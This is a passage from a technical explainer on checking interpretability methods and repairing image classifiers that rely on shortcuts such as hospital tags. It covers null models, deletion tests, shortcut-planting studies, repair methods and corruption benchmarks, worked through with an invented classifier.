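The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 null models and 0.0099 with 100. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the copies. A third experiment used representations of place names in Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the places' coordinates. The word representations at the model's input already explained about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones,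 so training had added something in this case.

The null model should match the claim being tested. Randomising only one block of layers tests whether that block matters, and comparing the model with a partly trained copy shows whether the finding appears early in training. The paper also mentions shuffled labels and random rotations of the activations.

Null models need careful interpretation when the finding is an attribution. The invented classifier gives the tag three times the weight of the disease evidence. If both weights came at random from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the tag's would be at least three times as large in about 20% of classifiers, so the imbalance alone is weak evidence that training favoured the tag. The classifier still depends on the tag, because adding one raises z by 3, and a random classifier with the same weights would depend on it just as much.

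*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts such problems into four kinds of failure. The examples here use the invented classifier:

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Another sample or seed would give another result | With ten random images, the tag's average attribution of 1.5 is typically off by about 0.45 |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | Someone fits a straight-line formula to a model that computes exclusive-or |
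| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | "It uses the disease" and "it uses the tag" both predict its answers on 98 of the 100 images |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The measurement concerns something else | A probe can read the hospital from a network's activations, and the tester reports that the diagnosis depends on it |

Larger samples and corrections for multiple tests reduce estimation error, and null models expose many mismatches. According to the paper, non-identifiability is the deepest problem, because more data of the same kind can't solve it.

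### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test removes the features that an explainer ranks highest, one after another, and records how quickly the network's score falls. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the features in the same order. If the ranking is right, the score should fall quickly in the deletion test and rise quickly in the insertion test.

For the tagged image with L = 1, the score z is 2. Deleting the tag and then the disease evidence lowers it to −1 and then −2, while the opposite order gives 1 and then −2. The score falls faster when the tag is deleted first, which supports ranking the tag first. Starting from an empty input with a score of −2, adding the tag first raises the score to 1, while adding the disease evidence first raises it only to −1. Here both the deletion and insertion tests agree with the attributions of 3 for the tag and 1 for the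 disease evidence.

The two tests can disagree when features are redundant. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either a or b is present, and the input contains both. Deleting a changes nothing because b is still there, which suggests that a doesn't matter. Adding a to an empty input raises the output from 0 to 1, which suggests that a matters completely. Both results are right, since a is enough to produce the output but not necessary. The same would happen with a network that can recognise a hospital by either its tag or its scanner, so the tester should run both tests and also delete features in groups.

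Images cause a further problem because a deleted region has to be filled with something else. A black rectangle over the lungs produces an X-ray unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall because the network reacts to the rectangle. As with a black baseline, the rectangle may also fail to remove a tag that is itself black. Binder and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by replacing the 30 highest-ranked regions in turn with patches from a blurred copy of the image. This removed texture but kept the colours, so a blurred patch would be a poor way to delete a colour cast.

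They acknowledge that deletion still creates implausible inputs and that different replacements give different results. But the deletion test examines the trained model, whereas randomisation replaces it with a network nobody would use. The network could be retrained on images with the regions removed so that such images resemble its training data, but the tester would then be studying a different network.

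A useful control is to delete randomly chosen regions of the same size. If deleting the top ten regions lowers a probability by 40 percentage points and deleting ten random ones lowers it by 35, the ranking is little better than random selection. The tester should also try at least two ways of filling the deleted regions, since an explainer that fills gaps with grey, as LIME can, has an advantage in a test that also uses grey.

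### Comparing explainers, seeds and nearby inputs

Two explainers can disagree without either being wrong. A gradient and a Shapley value measure different things, and two Shapley programs may use different baselines. The tester should first check whether the settings differ, and then compare the conclusions that matter, such as whether the tag ranks above the disease.

Agreement between explainers can also mislead. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all miss the tag's influence in the severe, untagged case when the baseline is zero. Because they miss it for the same reason, their agreement is little more evidence than a single result.

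Small changes to an input can also alter an explanation drastically. For the earlier model that returns the smaller of two numbers, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives all the credit to the first number at (1, 1.01) and all of it to the second at (1.01, 1), although the output is 1 both times. Here the explanation jumps because the model switches from one input to the other. Shapley values, which give ½ to each, don't show this switch. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Ghorbani and colleagues, who found unstable explanations after minor changes to images, and others who deliberately changed the explanation while keeping the prediction the same.

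LIME's result for an input can change with the random seed used to draw altered copies of that input. Drawing more copies should make the result more stable. The result can also change when developers retrain the network from a different random starting point. In that case, the two networks may have learned different rules, so the tester needs to examine the one that will be used.

Global explanations depend on the data as well as the model. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that outputs 1 when two numbers have the same sign and 0 otherwise. If the second number is spread evenly from −1 to 1, the partial dependence at any positive value of the first is 0.5. If it is spread evenly from −0.25 to 1, the partial dependence is 0.8, although the model hasn't changed.

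They prove limits on such changes. If a model's outputs stay between −B and B, then

change in partial dependence ≤ 2B · d

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new data give to any event. It is 0.375 in this example, so the limit is 0.75 and the actual change of 0.3 is well within it. The corresponding limit for ALE grows along the curve, because errors in the early steps carry over into the later ones. The right-hand end of an ALE curve therefore deserves the most caution.

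In experiments, partial dependence was on average more stable than the alternative, which averages only over examples that have the feature value being examined. But on a dataset of 768 patients, a program that searched for damaging changes to the data could usually alter either method's result drastically.

Baniecki and colleagues also ran a randomisation test, adding noise to the weights of three-layer networks on six datasets. In many cases the ALE curves changed much less than the partial dependence curves, even where accuracy had dropped sharply, which they count as a failure. ALE does respond to the weights, since in the invented classifier the curve for L rises by exactly L's weight. But a tester who chooses ALE because the inputs are correlated should check that the curves change when the model does.

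### Planting a shortcut

None of these checks shows that a person using the explainer would find a shortcut. Julius Adebayo, the first author of the 2018 randomisation study, later led a direct test. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) starts with an engineer who receives a network without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag.

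The researchers used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted one of three shortcuts in a single class of the training images: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they measured its spurious score:

spurious score = P(model answers j after the shortcut is added | model did not answer j before)

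Here j is the class that had the shortcut in training. Networks with a spurious score above 0.85 counted as defective. Normal networks had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts. The invented classifier has a spurious score of 1 because adding a tag changes all 50 of its "healthy" answers to "diseased".

They then compared heatmaps using SSIM in four ways:

- **Known shortcut (K-SSD):** the defective network's map for an image with the shortcut, against an ideal map that marks only the shortcut. High is good.
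- **Unknown shortcut (CCM, for "cause for concern"):** the defective and normal networks' maps for images without the shortcut. High means that the map gives no warning.
- **False alarm (FAM):** both networks' maps for images with the shortcut. High means that a normal network looks defective.
- **False alarm against the ideal map (FAM-GT):** the normal network's map against the map that marks only the shortcut. High is again bad.

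The explainers were the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. The table shows each explainer's result for hands and the range of results across all four for knees and dogs.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop. | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, K-SSD | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
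| Tag, CCM | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
| Tag, FAM | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Tag, FAM-GT | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Blur, K-SSD | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.29–0.35 |
| Blur, CCM | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.22–0.67 | 0.33–0.71 |
| Blur, FAM | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.33–0.58 | 0.47–0.73 |

When the image contained the tag, the maps highlighted it fairly well. Guided Backpropagation highlighted it best but also gave the strongest false alarms. All four explainers highlighted the tag even for networks that ignored it. None of them located the blur reliably. The results for stripes were similar to those for the tag.

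Concept testing (TCAV) distinguished defective networks from normal ones when the researchers tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, but not when they tested the blur. It gave no false alarms. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference for any shortcut. Influence functions retrieved more training images with the shortcut when the network was defective, but only if the tester chose a test image that contained the shortcut. A program that automatically cuts images into candidate concepts isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

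### What users did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts and told the other nothing. A control condition showed predictions without explanations. The median ratings were:

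| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Defective model, not told | Defective model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only TCAV led users to reject the defective model, and only when they had been warned. Among users who hadn't been warned, all three explanations lowered the defective model's rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant drop but not enough to keep the model out of a hospital. Users shown influence functions also gave the normal model a 3, so those explanations made them more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

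The participants judged dog photographs, and 99 of them had little or no familiarity with machine learning. A radiologist who knows how hospitals label X-rays might spot a tag sooner. A blur would probably still be hard to spot, because the heatmaps didn't locate it.

### Does image similarity match what people notice?

The user study matters partly because SSIM is a doubtful substitute for human judgment. Suppose two heatmaps are identical except over a tag that covers 1% of the image. Averaged over all patches, their SSIM would be about 0.99, but a person would see that one highlights the tag. Two maps of random speckle would score close to 0, although most people would say they look the same. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* reports a similar conflict in the 2018 study, where some measures showed a clear change between maps that looked alike.

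The unknown-shortcut results are hard to interpret for this reason. By Adebayo and colleagues' rule of thumb, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity. For hands with the tag, three of the four explainers fall in that range, so the defective network's maps were quite different from the normal network's. The researchers still conclude that the maps fail to reveal the tag. They may be right, because an engineer has no normal network to compare with, but the SSIM values don't demonstrate it. It would help to know how much the maps differ between two normal networks trained from different random starting weights.

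For a visible shortcut, a more direct measure is the share of total attribution that falls on it, compared with the share in a normal network. In the tagged image with L = 1, the tag receives 75% of the total attribution. A test with people is still needed to show whether they would notice this.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, responded by evaluating explainers without SSIM or human viewers. They trained a classifier to predict from an explanation whether it came from a network with a shortcut. The explainer's score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from networks not used to train it, so 0.5 is chance level. For each shortcut, they trained 100 defective and 100 clean networks and kept 30 of each for the final test.

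They first showed why a common scale was necessary. A made-up explainer that produced only noise scored 0.965 on K-SSD, barely below an ideal explainer's 1.000. Its divergence score was 0.51, compared with 0.82 for the ideal explainer.

The real tests used two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes. The heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients, and the other two methods retrieved influential training examples and extracted concepts:

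| Shortcut | dSprites: heatmaps | dSprites: examples | dSprites: concepts | 3dshapes: heatmaps | 3dshapes: examples | 3dshapes: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even with heatmaps of images that had no shortcut and belonged to unaffected classes. Cardozo and colleagues say these heatmaps show nothing obvious that a person could use. On dSprites, accuracy with heatmaps of such images was only 59% to 69%.

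The two studies are compatible, because explanations can contain traces of a shortcut that people fail to see. However, the classifier learned from 140 networks labelled as defective or clean, an advantage no engineer has, and Cardozo and colleagues trained a new classifier for each shortcut. Although the shortcut was absent from some of the images, the classifier had already been trained on networks with that defect. A high score could also reflect other side effects of training on altered images, and networks trained on simple shapes may leave clearer traces than those trained on X-rays.

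### Newer benchmarks and a test on one's own data

Recent benchmarks vary how strongly the shortcut predicts the label, because a network may not learn a weak shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) adds a coloured patch to between 0% and 100% of the dog images in a training set, in 17 steps, and then adds the patch to ships to see whether the network classifies them as dogs. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) places pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds, so the exact outline of the right evidence is known. Its shortcuts are a patch, a type of background and a tint over the whole image. Each matches the class 50%, 80% or 95% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, since there are ten classes. The tint is particularly useful because a heatmap has no single place to mark it.

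*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five shortcuts in sound recordings. The networks learned four of them. The method clearly identified three and described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for networks without a shortcut. These results are more encouraging than those of the 2022 user study, but with three successes out of four, the true success rate could plausibly be from 19% to 99%.

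Developers can run a similar test on their own data. They choose a harmless mark, toss a coin for each of ten new networks to decide whether to plant it in one class of the training data, and check the spurious scores to confirm that each network learned or ignored the mark as intended. A colleague who doesn't know about the mark then uses the explainer to judge which networks are defective. Someone who guessed would get at least nine of the ten right only about 1% of the time. A colleague who sees the same mark in several networks will start looking for it, so each network should have a different mark or a different judge. The marks should also resemble the shortcuts the developers fear, because finding a printed tag is little evidence that the explainer would reveal a difference in blur or brightness.

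## Confirming a suspected shortcut and checking a repair

An explanation can suggest that a model relies on a shortcut, but it can't confirm it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work on clinical models that often encoded a patient's age or sex, though this didn't always lead to unfair predictions. To find out whether a feature affects the answer, a tester has to change only that feature and run the model again. Developers who try to repair the model need the same kind of test to see whether the repair worked.

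### Changing the input

The simplest way to test a suspected shortcut is to add or remove the feature. In the invented classifier, z = L + 3T − 2, attributions suggested that the model relied on the tag, and adding a tag changed every "healthy" answer, giving a spurious score of 1. Suppose developers then repair the classifier so that z = 2L − 1. Adding a tag now has no effect, so the spurious score is 0, and the new classifier gets all four groups right.

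| Test | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 100 test images | 98% | 100% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 100% |
| Spurious score | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy with every tag removed | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy with all disease evidence removed | 98% | 50% |

The last two rows follow a test in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, which ran networks on images showing only the object or only the shortcut, then subtracted the shortcut-only accuracy from the object-only accuracy. The original classifier scores −48 percentage points and the repaired one +50.

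A tester who couldn't see the formulas would need more images. If adding a tag changes none of 50 answers, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that tags would change fewer than 5.8% of answers overall. Confirming the developers' claim of at most 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 images, with no changed answers.

Adding any mark to an image may change a few answers, so the tester also needs a comparison. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) added a patch to 9,000 test images that did not show cars. The patch changed 33.5% of the answers from networks that had learned it as a shortcut for cars, and 1.2% of the answers from matching networks that had not.

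A network can also react to traces of the editing. A pasted tag may have unnaturally sharp edges, and removing one with software may leave a blur. One control is to paste a blank label of the same size. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared each image with a matched version that lacked one visual cue. They excluded pairs where the removal failed, changed other content or left obvious traces. They also measured the change in score, because a feature can matter without changing the answer. For a tagged patient with L = 3, removing the tag lowers z from 4 to 1, but the answer is still "diseased".

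Testers can avoid editing by finding images that already contain the shortcut but not the object. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) tested whether networks scored such images lower for the object's class than images of the object. A ResNet-50, a common image network, had an average AUC of 0.630, where 0.5 is guessing. Unedited images have no editing artefacts, but they can differ in more than the shortcut. For example, healthy patients with a tag may also be older than those without one.

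When the suspected shortcut is in the background, the usual test is to swap the background. Waterbirds is a standard benchmark of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto land or water scenes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) puts each test bird on both kinds of background. Both versions contain a pasted bird, which makes this fairer than comparing a pasted bird with an untouched photograph. But a swap changes the colours, textures and lighting all at once, so it doesn't show which of them the network used.

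### Shortcuts that heatmaps miss

A shortcut such as size cannot be pasted into an image. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that attribution maps can also miss a model's sensitivity to size, position or colour, and cannot highlight the absence of a feature.

One of their datasets contains microscope images of follicles from rat ovaries. A network has to tell "primordial" follicles from "growing" ones by the layers of cells around the egg. Growing follicles are usually larger, but size does not define the class. A heatmap that highlights the follicle would not show whether the network uses the cell layers or the size. The researchers instead generated counterfactuals, which changed the follicle's size. In portraits, counterfactuals for "blond" added or removed make-up.

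A counterfactual that changes both the size and the cells would not show which change affected the network's prediction. Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), the explainer that Bender and colleagues used, therefore tries to change one feature at a time. It also blocks changes it has already tried, so later counterfactuals for the same image must use other features.

### Changing the activations

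Testers can also remove a feature inside the network, using its concept direction. If a is the list of activations, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and r is a reference point, the edited activations are

a′ = a − (a · v)v + (r · v)v

Every input then has as much of the concept as the reference point. In the invented classifier, L and T can again stand in for activations. With v = (0, 1) and an untagged reference image, the edit sets T to 0 for every image. The classifier's answer for all 50 tagged images changes to "healthy", which confirms that those answers depended on the tag.

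Removing a direction that mixes two features can give a false result. The earlier classifier, z = L − 0.5, ignores the tag, but its poorly fitted tag direction, (0.96, 1), also includes L. With (0, 0) as the reference point, removing this direction from a diseased patient with a tag lowers L from 1 to 0.02. The answer changes to "healthy", and the tester wrongly concludes that the classifier uses the tag.

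Removing almost anything from a network can do some damage, so random removals make a useful control. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) removed background concepts from a bird classifier and compared the result with removing the same number of randomly chosen, highly active concepts. This control would not reveal whether a removed direction encodes both the shortcut and a valid feature. To test for that, the tester has to check whether the edit also changes the network's outputs for images in which only the valid feature varies.

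Editing the wrong layer can hide a real shortcut. Wang and Lu replaced the activations at a cue's location with those from the matched image without the cue, one layer at a time. They calculated how much of the cue's effect this removed:

W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score of the image without the cue)

A value near 1 means the replacement removed nearly all of the effect. Depending on the dataset and network, W fell to a low value and stayed there in 86% to 93% of cases, and the drop typically came 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then the cue's influence had spread to other locations, so replacing the activations at the original location did little. A tester who edited only a late layer could have wrongly concluded that the network didn't use the cue.

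### Five ways to repair a network

Delzer and Bender compared five methods for repairing a network that has already learned a shortcut. Three of them use explanations.

Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC) makes the edit above a permanent layer of the network, but this may not be enough by itself. In the invented classifier, it leaves z = L − 2, which classifies all 100 test patients as healthy, so developers also have to retrain the part that follows. They must keep the earlier layers fixed during retraining, or the network may learn to represent the shortcut along another direction. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) found a similar problem in models that classify images through a list of learned concepts. In one type, removing the suspect concepts substantially reduced worst-group accuracy, while the paper's retraining method improved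 it.

Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC) retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the concept direction:

loss = ordinary error + λ · (∇h(a) · v)²

Here h is the part of the network after the chosen layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The invented classifier has a sensitivity of 3 to the tag, so its penalty is 9λ. The repaired version has a penalty of 0.

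Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) adds counterfactual images to the training data. Suppose the explainer puts a tag on a healthy patient's image and the classifier's prediction changes to "diseased". A teacher, such as a radiologist, sees that the lungs still look healthy, so CFKD adds the new image to the training data with the label "healthy". If CFKD does this for all 98 images that fit the pattern, adding or removing the tag as needed, the tag matches the label in only 98 of the resulting 198 images. CFKD discards counterfactuals that change the disease evidence itself.

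The other two methods don't use explanations, but they need a group label for each image. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers still extract the valid feature, but they may not. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) found in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* that deep layers contribute most to the loss of valid features. Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Group DRO) retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with high error. It also needs strong limits on the size of the network's weights, because a large network can otherwise memorise the few images in a rare group.

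### What the comparison found

Delzer and Bender used five datasets. In Squares, the network judges the brightness of a small square, and the background's brightness is the shortcut. Two contain celebrity portraits, with a watermark's opacity as the shortcut for smiling in one and gender as the shortcut for blond hair in the other. Camelyon17 contains images of tissue with and without breast cancer, and the shortcut is the colour cast of each hospital's images. The fifth is the follicle dataset.

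Each dataset except the follicles had two versions, each with 1,000 images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of images, the same proportion as in the invented test set. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut was evenly split in one class and matched the class in 98% of images in the other. Each version used 800 images for training and 200 for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop training). Each rare group therefore had 8 training images and 2 validation images. The 1,507 follicle images kept their natural, milder imbalance.

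The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups on test images, in percent. The methods that need group labels received the correct ones.

| Dataset | Unrepaired | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
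| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean of the nine | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |
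| Mean worst-group accuracy | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

The explanation-based methods generally did better, and CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine cases. But Group DRO matched P-ClArC on worst-group accuracy, and CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy on asymmetric Camelyon17 from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender couldn't find the cause of the drop, partly because judging whether an altered tissue image is realistic takes expert knowledge.

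The test conditions put DFR at a disadvantage. It works best with images not used in the original training, but here it had to reuse training images. The networks already classified most of these correctly, which left little error to learn from. CFKD had the advantage of a teacher, a second network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so the comparison is not fully independent. Because the researchers repaired only one trained network per dataset version, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

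### Missing labels and tiny validation sets

Because developers rarely have correct group labels, Delzer and Bender repeated the repairs with labels from SpRAy, which groups images by their attribution maps. In four of the nine cases, they couldn't get usable labels. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they usually had to mark the clusters by hand on a plot.

SpRAy's labels were nearly perfect for Squares. In the symmetric smiling dataset, it assigned 30 images to the group of unsmiling people with a strong watermark, but only 20% of them belonged there. In Camelyon17, it picked out images with a black bar across them rather than those with the hospital's colour cast, and in the blond dataset it often grouped portraits by background colour. The black bars and background colours may also be shortcuts, but they weren't the ones the repair was meant to remove. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC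 scored 68.8% on the follicles, below the unrepaired network's 72.5%.

Having only two validation images per rare group caused a separate problem. A model that classifies half of a rare group's images correctly has a 1 in 4 chance of getting both validation images right. The symmetric datasets have two rare groups, so its chance of getting all four right is 1 in 16. If developers try 20 such models with unrelated errors, there is a 72% chance that at least one gets all four right, and they may well choose it.

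For P-ClArC on the asymmetric blond dataset, validation accuracy was highest when the projection followed the first layer, but test accuracy was highest when it followed the sixth. For RR-ClArC on the follicles with SpRAy's labels, choosing by validation accuracy was little better than choosing at random. Choosing this way worked worst for methods with many settings, since each additional setting makes it more likely that a repair scores well on the validation data by chance. Developers with so few images of the rare groups should collect more before comparing repairs, even if that leaves less time for tuning.

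### How much the counterexamples contribute

The 2025 study by Bender and colleagues reports the same CFKD scores as the later comparison for the symmetric datasets and the follicles, so it does not count as separate confirmation, but it helps explain where the improvement comes from. When the researchers replaced the teacher with one that accepted or rejected counterfactuals at random, the repaired network fell to chance level on Squares. A human teacher, a second network and a program given the valid feature's location all improved the repaired network. The gain therefore came from informed feedback, not just from more images.

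The choice of explainer mattered as much. On Squares, two older counterfactual explainers left accuracy at 51.1%, compared with 94.5% for SCE. On Camelyon17, two of the older explainers made the network worse than it was before the repair. CFKD also worked when the shortcut matched the class in every training image, which left the rare groups empty. DFR and RR-ClArC can't be used in that case.

Because CFKD doesn't need group labels, Bender and colleagues choose the best version by "feedback accuracy", the share of counterfactuals for validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. This avoids relying on two images per group, but the measure uses the same explainer and teacher as the repair. If the explainer can't depict a particular shortcut, the repair won't address it and feedback accuracy won't reveal it.

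### Why the check must be separate from the repair

A repair can satisfy the explainer used to make it without removing the shortcut. Suppose retraining with a gradient penalty turns the invented classifier into

z = L + 3(3T² − 2T³) − 2

The gradient for the tag is 18T(1 − T), which is 0 with or without a tag, so the penalty disappears and a gradient map would assign the tag no importance. But T² and T³ equal T when T is 0 or 1, so the classifier gives exactly the same answers as before. Adding a tag would immediately reveal this, as would Integrated Gradients, which still attributes 3 to the tag in a tagged image when the baseline is (0, 0).

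*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* found a milder version of this in practice. Some of its training methods penalised attributions outside the object or rewarded attributions that matched the object's outline. These methods raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on test images where the shortcut no longer predicted the class. Training on images of the object alone raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The penalties used ordinary gradients, and the maps improved most for related explainers such as SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Maps from LIME, SHAP and a method that covers parts of the image improved less consistently.

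Successful repairs can also make explanations less faithful. With a strong background shortcut, training on the object alone improved accuracy and reduced the network's use of the background. But all six explainers then did worse in a test that altered the features they had ranked highest. An explainer that passed its checks on the original network should therefore be checked again on the repaired one.

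Fel and colleagues trained networks on images of birds whose background always matched their class, and penalised reliance on a background direction that they had measured from 64 birds shown on both backgrounds. When they kept this direction fixed, the network began to encode the background along a different one, which made the penalty ineffective. Remeasuring the direction every 50 training steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

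They also tested LEACE, a method that removes whatever a linear classifier could use to detect a concept. At the layer where they applied it, a newly trained linear detector of the background had an AUC of only 0.59. A more flexible detector still scored above 0.98, and linear detectors worked again within two layers. Testers should therefore train new detectors after a repair, including non-linear ones and ones at later layers. A successful detector shows only that the information is still there, so testers also need to swap the backgrounds to see whether the network uses it.

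The test images must also be new. *Stable but Wrong* repaired its networks with 50 counterexamples, about half showing other objects with the patch and half showing cars without it, and tested them on images not used for the repair. For comparison, it gave other networks a matched set of images without the patch. The counterexamples worked better than the matched images for all five starting networks. If the two sets were equally good, this would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

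Testing the repaired network on new images with the same shortcut still doesn't show whether it has switched to another one. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites earlier evidence of a "Whac-a-Mole" effect, in which reducing one shortcut increases reliance on another. If the tagged images are also slightly brighter, a network retrained to ignore the tag could use the brightness instead. Its spurious score for the tag would be 0, but it would still diagnose the disease in healthy patients with bright images. After each repair, testers should repeat the tests for every shortcut on their list and include images from a hospital that supplied no data for the original training or the repair.

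## Testing the changes that are expected

The list of expected variation includes changes that a model should withstand, such as a darker exposure, another scanner or another hospital. Software can simulate some of these changes, but testing others requires new data, because no program reproduces everything that differs between two hospitals. The tester also has to decide in advance how the output should change, if at all, since an unchanged answer isn't always a good result.

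### Damaging images in graded steps

Most tests of this kind follow ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It consists of ImageNet test photographs with artificial damage. As *BIRD* (2025) describes it, there are 19 corruptions in four categories (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), each with five levels of severity. For corruption c at severity s,

loss(c, s) = accuracy on clean images − accuracy on the same images with the corruption

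Researchers often report a single figure, the mean corruption error, which is the network's total error on each corruption divided by that of a reference network, averaged over the corruptions. A curve of accuracy loss against severity is more useful for checking an operating domain, because it shows where the model starts to fail. The loss is also a net figure. If blur changes 10 out of 100 answers from right to wrong and 8 others from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points, although 18 answers have changed.

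Researchers still use ImageNet-C, alongside newer sets. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) also tests on ten more corruptions, twelve that imitate three-dimensional effects, and damaged images for object detection. Developers can train a network on the standard corruptions, which makes the test easier than real use. *BIRD* therefore used 15 corruptions to make its teacher networks robust and saved four others, one from each category, for the final test.

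Severe damage can also remove the evidence, so *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity, which often obscures the object. Mild damage may do no harm, and *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that moderate degradation sometimes raises the accuracy of models that answer questions about images. Accuracy on clean images poorly predicts these effects. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated.

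### A stable answer from a model that ignores the evidence

Suppose a tester gradually fades the visible signs of disease in the invented test set, multiplying L by a number between 1 and 0. The original classifier computes z = L + 3T − 2, and the repaired one computes z = 2L − 1. The scores below are for a diseased patient with L = 1 and a tag.

| Signal remaining | Original: score | Original: accuracy, all images | Repaired: score | Repaired: accuracy, all images |
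|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 98% | 1 | 100% |
| 75% | 1.75 | 98% | 0.5 | 100% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 98% | 0 | 50% |
| 25% | 1.25 | 98% | −0.5 | 50% |
| 0% | 1 | 98% | −1 | 50% |

The original classifier still diagnoses the disease when no sign of it remains, because the tag alone is enough, so it loses no accuracy at any severity. The repaired classifier needs a score above 0, so it fails once the signal falls to half, and it loses 50 points of accuracy. A tester who compared only these losses would choose the classifier with the shortcut.

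Whether the repaired classifier is at fault depends on what radiologists can see. If they still recognise the disease at half strength, the classifier needs a lower threshold. If they can't, the label "diseased" no longer describes anything visible in the image. Radiologists should therefore read a sample of images at each severity before the tester counts errors.

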